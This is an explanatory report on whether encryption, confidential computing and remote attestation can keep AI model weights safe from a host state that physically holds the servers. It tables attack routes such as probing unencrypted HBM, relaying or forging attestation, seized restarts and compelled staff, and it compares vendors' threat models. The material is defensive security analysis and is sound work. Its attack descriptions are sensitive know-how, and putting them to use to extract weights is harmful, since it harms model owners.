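# Whether cryptography can protect AI model weights from a state that physically holds the servers

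## What does a state gain by holding the servers?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they make up nearly all of the model. During inference, when someone uses the model, a comparatively short program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies those by the weights through many layers, and turns the result back into text. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, so AI developers guard the weights closely.

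More and more of the servers that hold model weights are abroad. Since July 2025, the United States government has promoted exports of the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, servers, models and software together. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a policy explainer by elsiejang1, describes the emerging plan as American cloud firms operating data centers in partner countries. The developer whose weights run there (the owner) is then in one country and the servers are in another, whose government (the host state) can send police or soldiers into the building. The owner has encryption and tamper-resistant chips, but how well they can protect the weights from a government that physically holds the servers is an open question.

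### Why one copy is enough

A state that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) cited training estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Besides the weights, a thief needs only suitable chips, which a host state gets by taking over the data center, and the architecture, which is the layout of the model's layers. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from their structure.

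The owner of stolen weights cannot disable them the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the weights run on any suitable machine. The thief can also remove the model's safety restrictions and make further copies that nobody can count. RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were leading at the time, one from Meta and the other from the French company Mistral. The loss shrinks only as newer models make the stolen weights less valuable, so a protection that delays a thief for long enough can be nearly as good as a permanent one.

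The weights are also small enough to carry. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, 1 terabyte at 8 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, put the largest models of the time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

RAND counts the large size of model weights as a help to the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block. Sending 1 terabyte over a gigabit-per-second line takes more than two hours. But this only helps an owner who monitors what leaves the data center. A terabyte also fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, which somebody can carry out of a building that the host state controls.

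### Where ordinary encryption stops

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can recover it. Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in transit (moving over a network) and in use (in a computer's working memory during computation). Good methods for protecting the first two have existed for decades. The owner can encrypt the weights at home, send them across the host state's networks and leave them on disks there. A state that copies those disks gets a terabyte of unreadable data. If the cipher is sound and uses a 128-bit key, a state holding the disks would still need about ten trillion years to try every key at a billion billion guesses a second.

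Data is hardest to protect while it is in use. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the incoming number is 3, so the chip has to produce 1.5. An ordinary cipher turns 0.5 into bits with no arithmetical relation to 0.5, and multiplying those bits by 3 gives a result that no key can turn back into 1.5. The chip therefore needs the real number when it multiplies, and a language model uses its weights for every token it writes. So while the service runs, usable weights or the key to them have to be somewhere in the machine.

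Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt the weights, because it allows computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed. The industry's current solution is confidential computing, which runs the job in a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read with software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends it for weights under threat of theft.

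### The maxim about physical access

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is in *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an essay that Scott Culp wrote in 2000 for Microsoft's Security Response Center. The essay lists problems that people kept reporting as product flaws but that no patch could fix. Under Law 3, if "a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to your computer", then "it's not your computer anymore".

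Culp's examples range from a sledgehammer to a keyboard that hides a radio transmitter. The most relevant here is an intruder who copies the hard drive and takes the copy home, where he can guess passwords for as long as he likes. Law 7 adds that encrypted data is only as secure as its key. Culp reasoned that a key stored on the computer can always be found, because the computer's own software has to find it.

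Critics called Law 3 an excuse for leaving things broken. Eight years later Johansson, in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, conceded that people had used it to dismiss vulnerability reports. One report described a boot disk that let anyone at the machine reset the Windows administrator's password within a minute or two. He also saw a weak spot in the law, because whole-disk encryption had become practical by 2008, and his answer to whether the law still held was "a firm probably".

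Johansson thought much depended on where the key was kept. If it is in a chip inside the computer, so that the machine can start unattended, a well-funded attacker with permanent control has many ways to try to extract it. If it is on a separate device, the attacker has to get hold of the device or pressure the person who carries it. Once the computer is running, in his view, "all bets are off". That warning applies to an AI server in use, which runs with its secrets loaded, often for weeks at a time. Johansson's exception applies to weights stored on a disk with the key kept elsewhere.

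Microsoft reissued the laws in 2011. Roger's post on a company blog, *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)*, gives the revised list. Law 1, on running a stranger's program, is softer (the computer is now "not solely" yours), and Law 3 is unchanged. Microsoft's current guidance for security architects uses "bad actor" instead of "bad guy" and tells them to assume physical exposure rather than treat it as an exception.

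The law is an unproven rule of experience, though, and it applies only when access is "unrestricted". Culp was thinking of personal computers whose disks anyone with a screwdriver could read. A chip that resists opening restricts access even for the person holding it, and the law alone can't be used to predict how well such a chip will resist.

### The case that possession is not enough

The chipmaker NVIDIA makes the opposite claim most boldly. Its *What Is Confidential Computing?* says the technology gives owners "cryptographic assurance" that their weights are safe on infrastructure they do not own. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers this security wherever the infrastructure is. The company now has a version for AI developers that rent whole servers, called Confidential Bare Metal. It launched on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's Chinese news item *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*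 (2026).

In NVIDIA's published design for models on a customer's premises, the weights arrive encrypted. The hardware then produces signed evidence of what it is and what software it is running, a step known as remote attestation. A key-release service checks the evidence, and the isolated workload can read the weights only if the evidence passes. NVIDIA concludes that the developer "retains exclusive control" of the weights.

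A state that seizes a server gets a metal case, circuit boards, cables and disks. If everything on the disks and cables is encrypted, and the key goes only to a genuine chip in an approved configuration, then the weights are unencrypted only inside the chip, on a few square centimeters of silicon. The state could switch the model off but not read its weights.

The argument requires chips that can resist laboratory attacks, and independent researchers doubt that current products were built for this. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that designers of today's server processors accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in return for speed. Buyers therefore have to judge the site separately from the attestation, and trust the cloud company to keep intruders away from the hardware. That also explains how Microsoft can publish Law 3 and still sell confidential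 virtual machines in its own data centers, where it controls physical access. On a host state's territory, the guards answer to the state, which is the possible attacker. *Security Model*, the AI developer Cohere's description of its own confidential service, lists attacks that need deep physical access as a risk that Cohere has not fully eliminated.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's standards group, whose stated aim is that reading protected data should not be "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on how much the data is worth to the attacker. Spending $10 million on equipment and specialists would make no sense to steal a payroll file, but would be well worth it for weights that cost hundreds of millions to produce.

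### What a host state has that a thief lacks

The host state can enter the data center with a warrant or for a safety inspection, whereas a burglar has to break in, get out and avoid arrest. The state's law may also forbid the data center's staff to tell the owner. elsiejang1 points to this danger in export projects, where the state may compel local employees or operators to cooperate with its intelligence services.

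Holding the servers also gives a state time to attack them. It can keep an encrypted disk for decades and wait for someone to break the cipher. It has less time with a running server, because the contents of working memory fade soon after the power fails, and an owner who notices something odd can stop sending keys. But the state controls the building, so it can keep the electricity on while technicians work and decide what the owner's cameras show.

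Spare machines may matter more than either. The state can buy servers of the same type, or take them from another rack, and ruin as many as it likes while its engineers learn how to attack them. A thief with a single stolen server gets one attempt, but a state can succeed with a method that destroys nine chips and works on the tenth.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic partly cover this adversary. They assume an attacker who completely controls every machine and network outside the protected area. But they class physical attacks on the hardware among the inherent risks of the components, and they allow that some of those risks may lie outside the threat model. The host state still does not control the owner's offices, a key service that the owner runs in its own country, or (in most countries) the factory that made the chips.

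How a state uses these powers depends on whether it wants the owner to know. If it copies the weights covertly, the service keeps running and the unsuspecting owner keeps sending new models, so one working method can yield every later version as well. However, the state has to avoid outages and keep the machines passing their checks. If it seizes the servers openly, it no longer has to do either, and it gains the computing power too. But seizure also warns the owner, who can then withhold keys and future models. That leaves the state with a diplomatic dispute and only what it can extract from the machines it took.

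### The routes and the three verdicts

The table lists the ways a host state might use its position. A state could combine some of them, for example by opening one chip to forge the attestation of another.

| Route | What the host state does | What it is after |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen disks | Copies or removes the storage drives | Stored weights, and any keys left beside them |
| Tapped links | Records traffic between chips, between servers or on the line abroad | Weights or keys on the move |
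| Hostile administrators | Uses control of the operating system or management tools | Weights in working memory, read by software |
| Memory probing | Attaches instruments to the memory or its wiring while the server runs | Weights or keys in use |
| Forged attestation | Passes off a machine it controls as a genuine, approved one | The decryption key, which the owner then sends |
| Opened chips | Strips the packaging and reads or alters the circuits in a laboratory | Secrets that the maker placed in the chip |
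| Side channels | Measures power use, radio emission or timing | Keys or weights, worked out from the measurements |
| Outputs | Collects the model's answers in bulk | Material for training an imitation |
| Compelled people | Orders or pressures staff, operators or suppliers | Passwords, keys, access or silence |
| Seizure and shutdown | Takes the site openly, or cuts its power and network | The machines, or an end to the service |

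Each route gets one of three verdicts. A route is *closable in principle* if a sound measure stops whoever holds the machine, at ordinary cost. It is *closable at high cost* if a known design stops the state, or delays it beyond the weights' useful life, but makes the system much more expensive, slower or less flexible. It is *not closable* if no technical measure at the site can stop the state. The owner then has to rely on something away from the site, such as a treaty, the threat of retaliation, or a decision to keep the most valuable weights at home.

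These verdicts apply to what engineers could build, so a route that can be closed in principle may still be open on every server now on sale. Nobody can prevent a shutdown, but it only interrupts the service, which the owner can restore elsewhere. A single open copying route, however, is enough for the owner to lose the weights for good.

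## Where in a running server can the weights be read?

A typical AI server has one or two ordinary processors and eight AI chips. The processors run the operating system, fetch the weights from disk and assign work to the AI chips, which do nearly all the multiplying. Each AI chip has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips inside the same package. A large model does not fit on one AI chip, so the server splits it across several.

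The table follows the weights through a server that has NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and runs with confidential computing switched on.

| Place | Encrypted? | Whose key? | Who could read the weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Yes | The owner's | Only someone with the owner's key |
| Processor cores and caches | No | None | The owner's software, or someone who can probe inside a running processor |
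| Main memory | Yes | The processor's, a new one for each virtual machine | The owner's software, through the processor |
| Link from processor to AI chip | Yes | A session key that the two ends agree on at startup | The owner's software and the AI chip |
| HBM | No | None | The owner's software, or someone who can attach instruments inside the package |
| Compute cores of the AI chip | No | None | The owner's software, or someone who can probe inside a running AI chip |
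| Links between AI chips | Yes | Session keys that the chips hold | The AI chips at either end |

A state that copies the disks, the main memory or the traffic on the cables gets only encrypted data. The weights are unencrypted inside the chip packages, where they stay in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the service runs.

### How the processor isolates a workload

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the hardware among them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and any administrator who controls it can read everything in the virtual machines' memory. A confidential virtual machine blocks this access. It is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for the isolated areas that confidential computing provides.

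*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works. A small security processor, on the same piece of silicon as the main one, generates a random key for each virtual machine. It loads the key into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic to main memory. The controller encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never gets the key. When the virtual machine pauses, the main processor also encrypts the numbers it was working on.

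Even if memory is encrypted, the hypervisor could tamper with it, because it decides which part of the physical memory each virtual machine uses. It could swap two blocks of data, or put back an old one, without being able to read either. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block and check it when software uses the memory. Intel's equivalent, TDX, also has an encryption engine in the memory controller, as Yang and Jog explain in *LÆGIS* (2026).

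After the owner's key service has remotely checked the confidential virtual machine and released the key, the owner's software decrypts the weights inside that machine. An administrator who then dumps the main memory gets ciphertext. A technician who puts an interposer (a small circuit that observes the traffic) between the processor and its memory also gets ciphertext, although researchers have found ways to exploit encrypted traffic.

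### How the AI chip joins the protected area

NVIDIA extended confidential computing to AI chips in 2023 with the Hopper-generation H100. In confidential mode, the chip sets aside a protected region of its HBM and blocks outside requests to read it. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the chip also disables its debugging port and performance counters, gives remote-management tools only basic health data, and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

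The weights reach the chip over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and agrees on a secret session key with the chip at startup. The driver encrypts the weights with this key and places them in a bounce buffer, a region of main memory that other software on the server can read. The chip then fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and checks a tag that exposes any tampering. Both ends also count the messages, so the chip rejects a recording of an earlier transfer.

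Without this encryption, the link would be one of the easier places to steal a model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an attack called Hermes that rebuilt a neural network without loss from PCIe traffic alone. Encrypting the link adds little delay. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes a second into a single B200 GPU. Eight GPUs loading in parallel at that rate would take in a terabyte of weights in about 13 seconds.

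The AI chip's protection depends on the processor's. The confidential virtual machine handles the weights before the AI chip gets them, holds the session keys and has full rights to configure the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken the AI chip's protection too. They also list a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's processor protections. A state that defeats the processor's protection can take the weights there without opening an AI chip.

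Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this because NVIDIA publishes few details and most of the firmware is closed. They monitored the open parts of the driver as it exchanged data with the chip and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. They also found a gap in the link's protection. According to the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves the command queue's bookkeeping data readable. That data could help an attacker learn what the chip is doing, but it does not reveal the weights.

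### Unencrypted weights in HBM

When the weights arrive, the AI chip decrypts them and stores them as plaintext in its memory (HBM), as Yang and Jog describe. Gu and colleagues agree with them. The chip controls which programs may read the protected region, but this doesn't stop someone who attaches an instrument to the memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in the memory. That seems to be wrong, given the other two accounts and their own breakdown of what the system encrypts, which covers only the PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between chips.

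HBM is also where the weights are easiest to read in full. Jain and colleagues point out that a server loads them once, at startup, and then reads the same numbers for every token. The standard software also places them in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore take several readings and use one to fill the gaps in another.

Chip designers accept this because HBM is hard to reach. Ordinary memory sits on the circuit board, where a technician can reach the wiring. The layers of an HBM stack connect through the silicon, and the stack shares a sealed package with the AI chip. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the memory is technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Yang and Jog call the security of HBM a "widely adopted assumption". That description is fair because the security rests on how hard the attack looks.

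The assumption is weaker against a host state, which has spare servers to ruin. The state does have to read every chip that holds a share of the weights, and a terabyte of weights needs at least six B200s, which have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each. But if the owner keeps loading the same model, the state can read one share from one server and the next from another weeks later. The owner's best warning might be an unusual number of failed chips.

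### Do newer or rival chips change this?

NVIDIA's newer chip generations mainly protect more of the wiring. On Hopper, eight chips can work inside one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast chip-to-chip link) is unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Blackwell encrypts NVLink. With a compatible processor, it can also encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, so it no longer needs the bounce buffer.

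Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 AI chips and 36 processors. Sina reported in October 2026 that NVIDIA had since extended confidential computing to the previous generation's rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72.

It is less clear whether Rubin encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA promises that the system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but this could mean the same access control as before. VentureBeat reported that the rack "encrypts every bus", and an engineer might count the wiring between an AI chip and its HBM as a bus. Neither says that Rubin's HBM holds ciphertext. NVIDIA would have good reason to advertise such a change, so an owner should assume that the weights in Rubin's HBM are readable until the company says otherwise.

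elsiejang1's survey of public documentation found on-chip confidential computing only on NVIDIA's AI chips. AMD's Instinct chips can set up an encrypted and authenticated channel to a confidential virtual machine, but they have no isolated area of their own. Google's TPUs check their own software at startup, but a Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that they did not yet support confidential computing. The survey found no on-chip memory encryption on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. Developers mix suppliers, as Anthropic does with chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and elsiejang1 warns that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data center that runs them.

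### What confidential computing costs today

Until recently, the usual objection to confidential computing was that it slowed the server down. Jain and colleagues still put the extra delay at roughly 10–20%, and say that most inference runs without confidential computing. Recent tests on Blackwell show a much smaller slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran each job twice on one server with eight B200 AI chips, changing only whether confidential computing was on and keeping the same disks, model files and chips. A well-configured model on a single chip lost less than 1% of its throughput (the amount of text it produces per second). A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% on four chips and about 3% on eight. Training on eight chips lost 10–13%, because the chips exchange far more encrypted data during training.

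They also measured performance losses of 30–40%, which they traced mostly to poorly adapted software. Each command the processor sends to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer with confidential computing on. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.41 times as long with confidential computing on as with it off, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled the commands into one.

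NVIDIA's own results are similar but a little worse. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a model with 397 billion weights on the B300, a later Blackwell chip, with between 4 and 256 users at a time. Throughput fell by 2.0–7.5% with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and by 1.0–3.6% with prompts of about 8,000. The article's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the top of the measured range.

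The slowdown in these tests is small enough that an owner has little reason to leave confidential computing off. But the tests can't show how much encrypting HBM would add. The slowdown is small partly because the AI chip reads its memory and multiplies just as it does without protection. The extra time is spent on commands and on moving data between chips.

### Would encrypting HBM cost too much?

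Jain and colleagues write that encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead" on every memory access. A rough calculation suggests that this is too strong.

The memory in a rack of 72 Rubin chips can deliver about 1.6 petabytes a second, or about 22 terabytes a second for each chip. Jon Peddie Research gives the same figure per chip, while SemiAnalysis expects the first chips to manage closer to 20. AES, the standard cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a hardware engine that takes in a new block on every cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 32 gigabytes a second. Each chip would need roughly 700 of these engines to keep up with its memory at 22 terabytes a second.

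The 700 engines would take up about 1% of the chip. A fast AES engine needs something like a million transistors. Even at five million each, 700 engines would need 3.5 billion, and Jon Peddie Research puts the Rubin chip at 336 billion. The engines would also add perhaps 10 or 20 nanoseconds to each memory read, which already takes several hundred on an AI chip.

Electricity might be the larger cost. At 22 terabytes a second, each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) the engines use per byte adds 22 watts. If they needed three picojoules per byte, they would draw 66 watts, about 6% of the 1,100 watts at which NVIDIA capped each B300 in its speed test. An owner of very valuable weights would probably accept that.

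The overhead is higher if the memory also has to detect tampering. Encryption hides the data, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the memory returns the latest data written rather than an older copy. The traditional solution stores a counter and a check value for each small piece of memory and protects them with a tree of further checks. Yang and Jog note that SGX, an older Intel technology, reserved 25% of its protected memory for this. The same share of a Rubin chip's 288 gigabytes would be 72 gigabytes. AMD's and Intel's current technologies don't use such a tree. Encryption alone would stop a thief who can only read the memory, but a thief who can also change its contents might get around it.

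The overhead of encrypting HBM looks acceptable, and encryption would leave a state with the harder job of probing the AI chip's own circuits, where the weights and the memory key would still be readable. But only the chipmaker can add it, and only to chips it has not yet built. It also would not stop an attacker who uses the chip's firmware to read the memory, because the memory controller would decrypt whatever it fetched.

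### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, a software defense for existing chips, to make a stolen copy of HBM hard to use. They assume the thief gets the raw bytes but not the records of where the software put each part of the model. On an ordinary server, the thief hardly needs those records because the weights sit in large blocks in a predictable order.

CloakLM removes that order in three ways. It shapes traffic on the PCIe link so a thief can extract less data. It shuffles the weights between and within the model's layers so the order of memory accesses no longer reveals the model's structure. It also scatters the blocks across physical memory. The model still runs normally because the AI chip already translates the addresses programs use into physical locations, and CloakLM only changes that translation. Jain and colleagues report nearly normal speed in tests with LLaMA and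 Qwen models.

CloakLM states its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It does not change the weights' values, so a thief has to put the blocks of weights back in order. If the blocks are 2 megabytes each, a terabyte of weights makes 500,000 of them. The thief could not try every order, but could probably work block by block, since blocks from the same part of a model have similar statistics and a correct match can be tested.

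An attacker may also have a shortcut, because the AI chip needs the map of the real locations to run and normally keeps it in the same HBM. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the defense fails against an attacker who can read the map or who controls the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. CloakLM might frustrate another customer of the same data center who steals a partial copy. But it would probably delay a state with a complete copy and a team of specialists by only some weeks or months, so CloakLM alone does not stop a state from getting the weights by probing the memory.

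### What the makers exclude

The makers do not claim to stop everything a host state could do. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's confidential computing addresses "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues put opening the package to probe HBM among the attacks it does not address.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers models that run on a customer's premises, promises protection against an administrator who reads memory or a thief who copies disks. But it excludes "side channels, or physical attack", without limiting the exclusion to sophisticated attacks. It also excludes flaws in the owner's own inference software and dishonest administrators of the key service. NVIDIA's promise that the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights therefore does not cover someone who takes the server apart.

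NVIDIA's stated goals include making sure that interposers on main memory cannot leak data. But the processor maker is responsible for encrypting main memory, and Asad and colleagues list interposers among the attacks that AMD's threat model excludes, along with probing the memory chips, disturbing the voltage and opening the package. An owner who read only NVIDIA's goals would believe that the system covers an attack that AMD, one of its two processor suppliers, does not promise to stop.

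In its threat model, AMD does not trust the cloud company to run the hypervisor honestly, but it assumes that the company, which also controls the building, will not physically attack the chip. In a data center abroad, users in effect have to trust the host state not to attack it.

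## What do remote attestation and keys held abroad protect?

An owner who runs a model abroad sends the server the encrypted weights and, later, the key. The key is only 32 bytes long, and whoever has it can read all the weights. The owner must therefore decide which machines may have the key and for how long. Remote attestation helps the owner choose the machines. Holding the key at home lets the owner stop sending it, but this offers less protection than it first seems to.

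### From challenge to decrypted weights

Remote attestation is an exchange between a prover, the machine that has to show what it is running, and a verifier, which checks the answer. Here the prover is the server abroad and the verifier is a key service in the owner's country. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built an attestation system on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. On similar hardware, a typical key release would go like this:

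1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine and asks for the key. The key service replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The processor measures the software. It computes a hash of the virtual machine's contents, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the software changes. The AI chip measures its own firmware and records whether confidential mode is on.
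3. The virtual machine generates a public key and a matching private key. It puts the random number and a fingerprint of the public key into the report. The private key stays inside the TEE.
4. A small isolated program on the processor, called the quoting enclave, checks that the report came from the same processor and signs it with the attestation key. The AI chip signs a report of its own.
5. The key service checks the signatures. It follows a chain of certificates from each attestation key up to a root key that belongs to the chipmaker, and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
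6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine recovers the weights' key with its private key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the AI chip over the encrypted link.

The random number stops the state from reusing an earlier report from an uncompromised machine. Encrypting the weights' key with the public key in the report stops an administrator from reading it as it passes through the server's ordinary software.

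Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the AI chip can get the key. The processor forwards encrypted weights that it cannot read, so a flaw in the processor's protection no longer exposes them. NVIDIA's current design does not work this way, so the owner has to trust both chips.

### What the owner has to assume

Even when every attestation check passes, a key service still relies on assumptions it cannot check. Asad and colleagues describe most of these assumptions for AMD's processors, and key release adds a few more.

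| Assumption | What the host state could get if it is false |
|---|---|
| The chipmaker built in no backdoor and guards its root keys | Valid certificates for machines of the state's choice |
| Only the chip can use its attestation key | Forged reports |
| The security firmware has no exploitable flaws | False measurements, or the keys that the firmware handles |
| The ciphers, hashes and signatures are sound | Forged reports, or keys from recorded traffic |
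| The certificates are authentic and the list of revoked ones is up to date | Approval for a chip that someone has already broken |
| The AI chip is genuine and belongs to the same protected area | Weights sent to an unprotected chip |
| The approved software does not leak the weights | The weights, through an ordinary bug |
| The key service follows its own rules and only the owner controls it | The key itself |
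| Nobody physically attacks the running machine | The weights or keys in use |

A measurement identifies the approved software but doesn't show whether it is any good. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will correctly measure an image with a backdoor in it. The measurement also covers only the software as it was at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later. An owner can reduce these risks by keeping the program small, auditing it and refusing keys to every other version.

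Careful engineering can support most of these assumptions, but the last one depends on the host state. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from real processors.

### A genuine chip in an unknown room

An attestation report identifies a chip and its software, and contains almost nothing about their surroundings. AMD's current firmware adds the result of one startup test for memory that responds to two different addresses. But the report has no field for who guards the building or whether someone has attached an instrument to the wiring.

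*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains how an attacker can use this gap. Suppose the state can read everything on one machine. When the owner tries to send a key to a server in a guarded data center, the state diverts the request to its own machine. That machine passes the key service's checks because it is also genuine and runs the approved software.

Better protocols have not fully solved this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for secure internet connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential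 Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how an attacker can get the same result by copying the secrets that let an approved machine read its messages, then reading those messages elsewhere.

Sakurai's remedy is for the organization that runs the machines to sign a certificate for each processor's unique ID. The key service then rejects any chip without one. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way, and AMD can give a registered cloud company its own attestation keys. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

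Such a list would help against a host state if the owner drew it up before the servers left the owner's country. The state could still buy spare servers and practice its attack on them. But an attestation key taken from a spare would be useless, because its certificate is tied to the spare's ID, which isn't on the list. The state would have to carry out the final attack on a listed machine, and the owner would notice if several listed machines failed.

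The list does not show who is holding a listed machine. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and a host state can reach them. Timing a server's replies would not show who holds it either. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the server is at most 200 kilometers from the computer that challenged it. An owner with a trusted computer nearby might notice that someone had moved a server to a distant laboratory, but the state could bring the laboratory equipment to the data center instead.

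### Where the owner can keep the key

Cloud companies sell their own key-management services, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a cloud company's administrators can typically reconfigure a customer's services, including the security policies. An owner who worries about the host state would therefore rather keep the key out of the administrators' reach.

Owners usually encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key. They can store the encrypted data key beside the weights, since it is useless without the master key.

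An external key manager runs outside the cloud company's systems, in this case in the owner's country. The server sends it the encrypted data key and an attestation report. If the report passes, the manager decrypts the data key and returns it in a form that only the TEE can open. The owner can log every request and refuse any of them.

The master key usually sits in a hardware security module, a hardened device that uses the key on request but never releases it. A hacker who broke into the owner's key manager could submit requests until someone noticed, but could not copy the master key.

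The owner can also split the master key among several holders, so that no single office can release it. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the secret is 7, the owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives three holders one point each: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7. A single holder has only one point, and a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic, so that a government that compels one holder to give up a share learns nothing about the key. To require three or more holders, they replace the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

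Under RAND's requirements for its two highest security levels, however, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them, the TEE itself should generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights. The key then never crosses a border, but it always remains in the host state's territory, and the owner cannot withhold it.

### Why the data key has to cross the border

Hardware modules and split keys protect the master key, which stays in the owner's country. But the AI chip needs the unencrypted weights to compute, so the owner has to either send the data key that decrypts them to the host state's territory or decrypt the weights at home and send those.

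Sending decrypted weights would gain nothing, because the owner would have to encrypt them again for the journey and the server would need the key. Keeping the weights at home and sending each part only when the chip needed it would be too slow. A model that uses all of its weights for every token would need the whole terabyte sent again each time, which takes 80 seconds even at 100 gigabits per second. The weights would also still end up unencrypted in the chip.

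Holding keys abroad lets the owner decide when the data key enters the host state, but once the key is there, only the chips protect it.

### One server, four events

Suppose an owner has put a one-terabyte model on a server in a host state. The disks hold the weights, encrypted with AES under a 256-bit data key. The master key is in a hardware security module in the owner's home country, and the server gets the data key only after it passes attestation.

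If the police remove the disks, the state gets a terabyte of unreadable data and perhaps the encrypted data key stored beside it. But it may also have recorded the message that delivered the data key. If that message was protected by an older method that someone later breaks, the state can recover the data key and decrypt the disks. In principle, the owner can keep stolen disks unreadable by delivering the key with a newer, post-quantum method, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

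If the state takes the whole server while it is switched off, it gets the same ciphertext and working chips, with no weights left in memory. But the secrets behind the attestation keys are built into the chips and survive without power. The state can therefore switch the server on in its own building, start the approved software and request the data key, and the server will pass every check. The owner can take the machine off the approved list if they know about the seizure, but otherwise the restart looks like a server coming back from maintenance. Requiring a trusted person to confirm each restart would help, if the state cannot pressure that person.

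Seizing the server while it is running gives the state much more. The data key may still be in the virtual machine's memory, and all the weights are unencrypted in the HBM. The state still has to get past the chips' protection, but it no longer needs anything from the owner. It can cut the network so that no shutdown order arrives, keep the electricity on and bring its instruments to the rack. Meanwhile, it may be able to keep using the model if the service accepts requests from inside the building.

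In the fourth case, nobody touches the server, but the two governments fall out and the owner's key service stops responding. A server that is already running keeps working because the weights are in memory and it doesn't need the key again. After a restart, it has only the encrypted weights and no key to decrypt them. The state can use the running servers until they stop, and it keeps whatever it can extract from them before then.

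If the owner destroys every copy of the master key and nobody has extracted the data key, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes unreadable, including copies that the state made in secret. But withdrawing the key has no effect on weights that the state has already decrypted. If the state read them out of the HBM in March and the owner withdraws the key in June, the state can still run the March copy. Encrypting the same weights again under a new key does not help either, because a new key protects only what the state has not yet seen, such as the next model.

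### What short leases change

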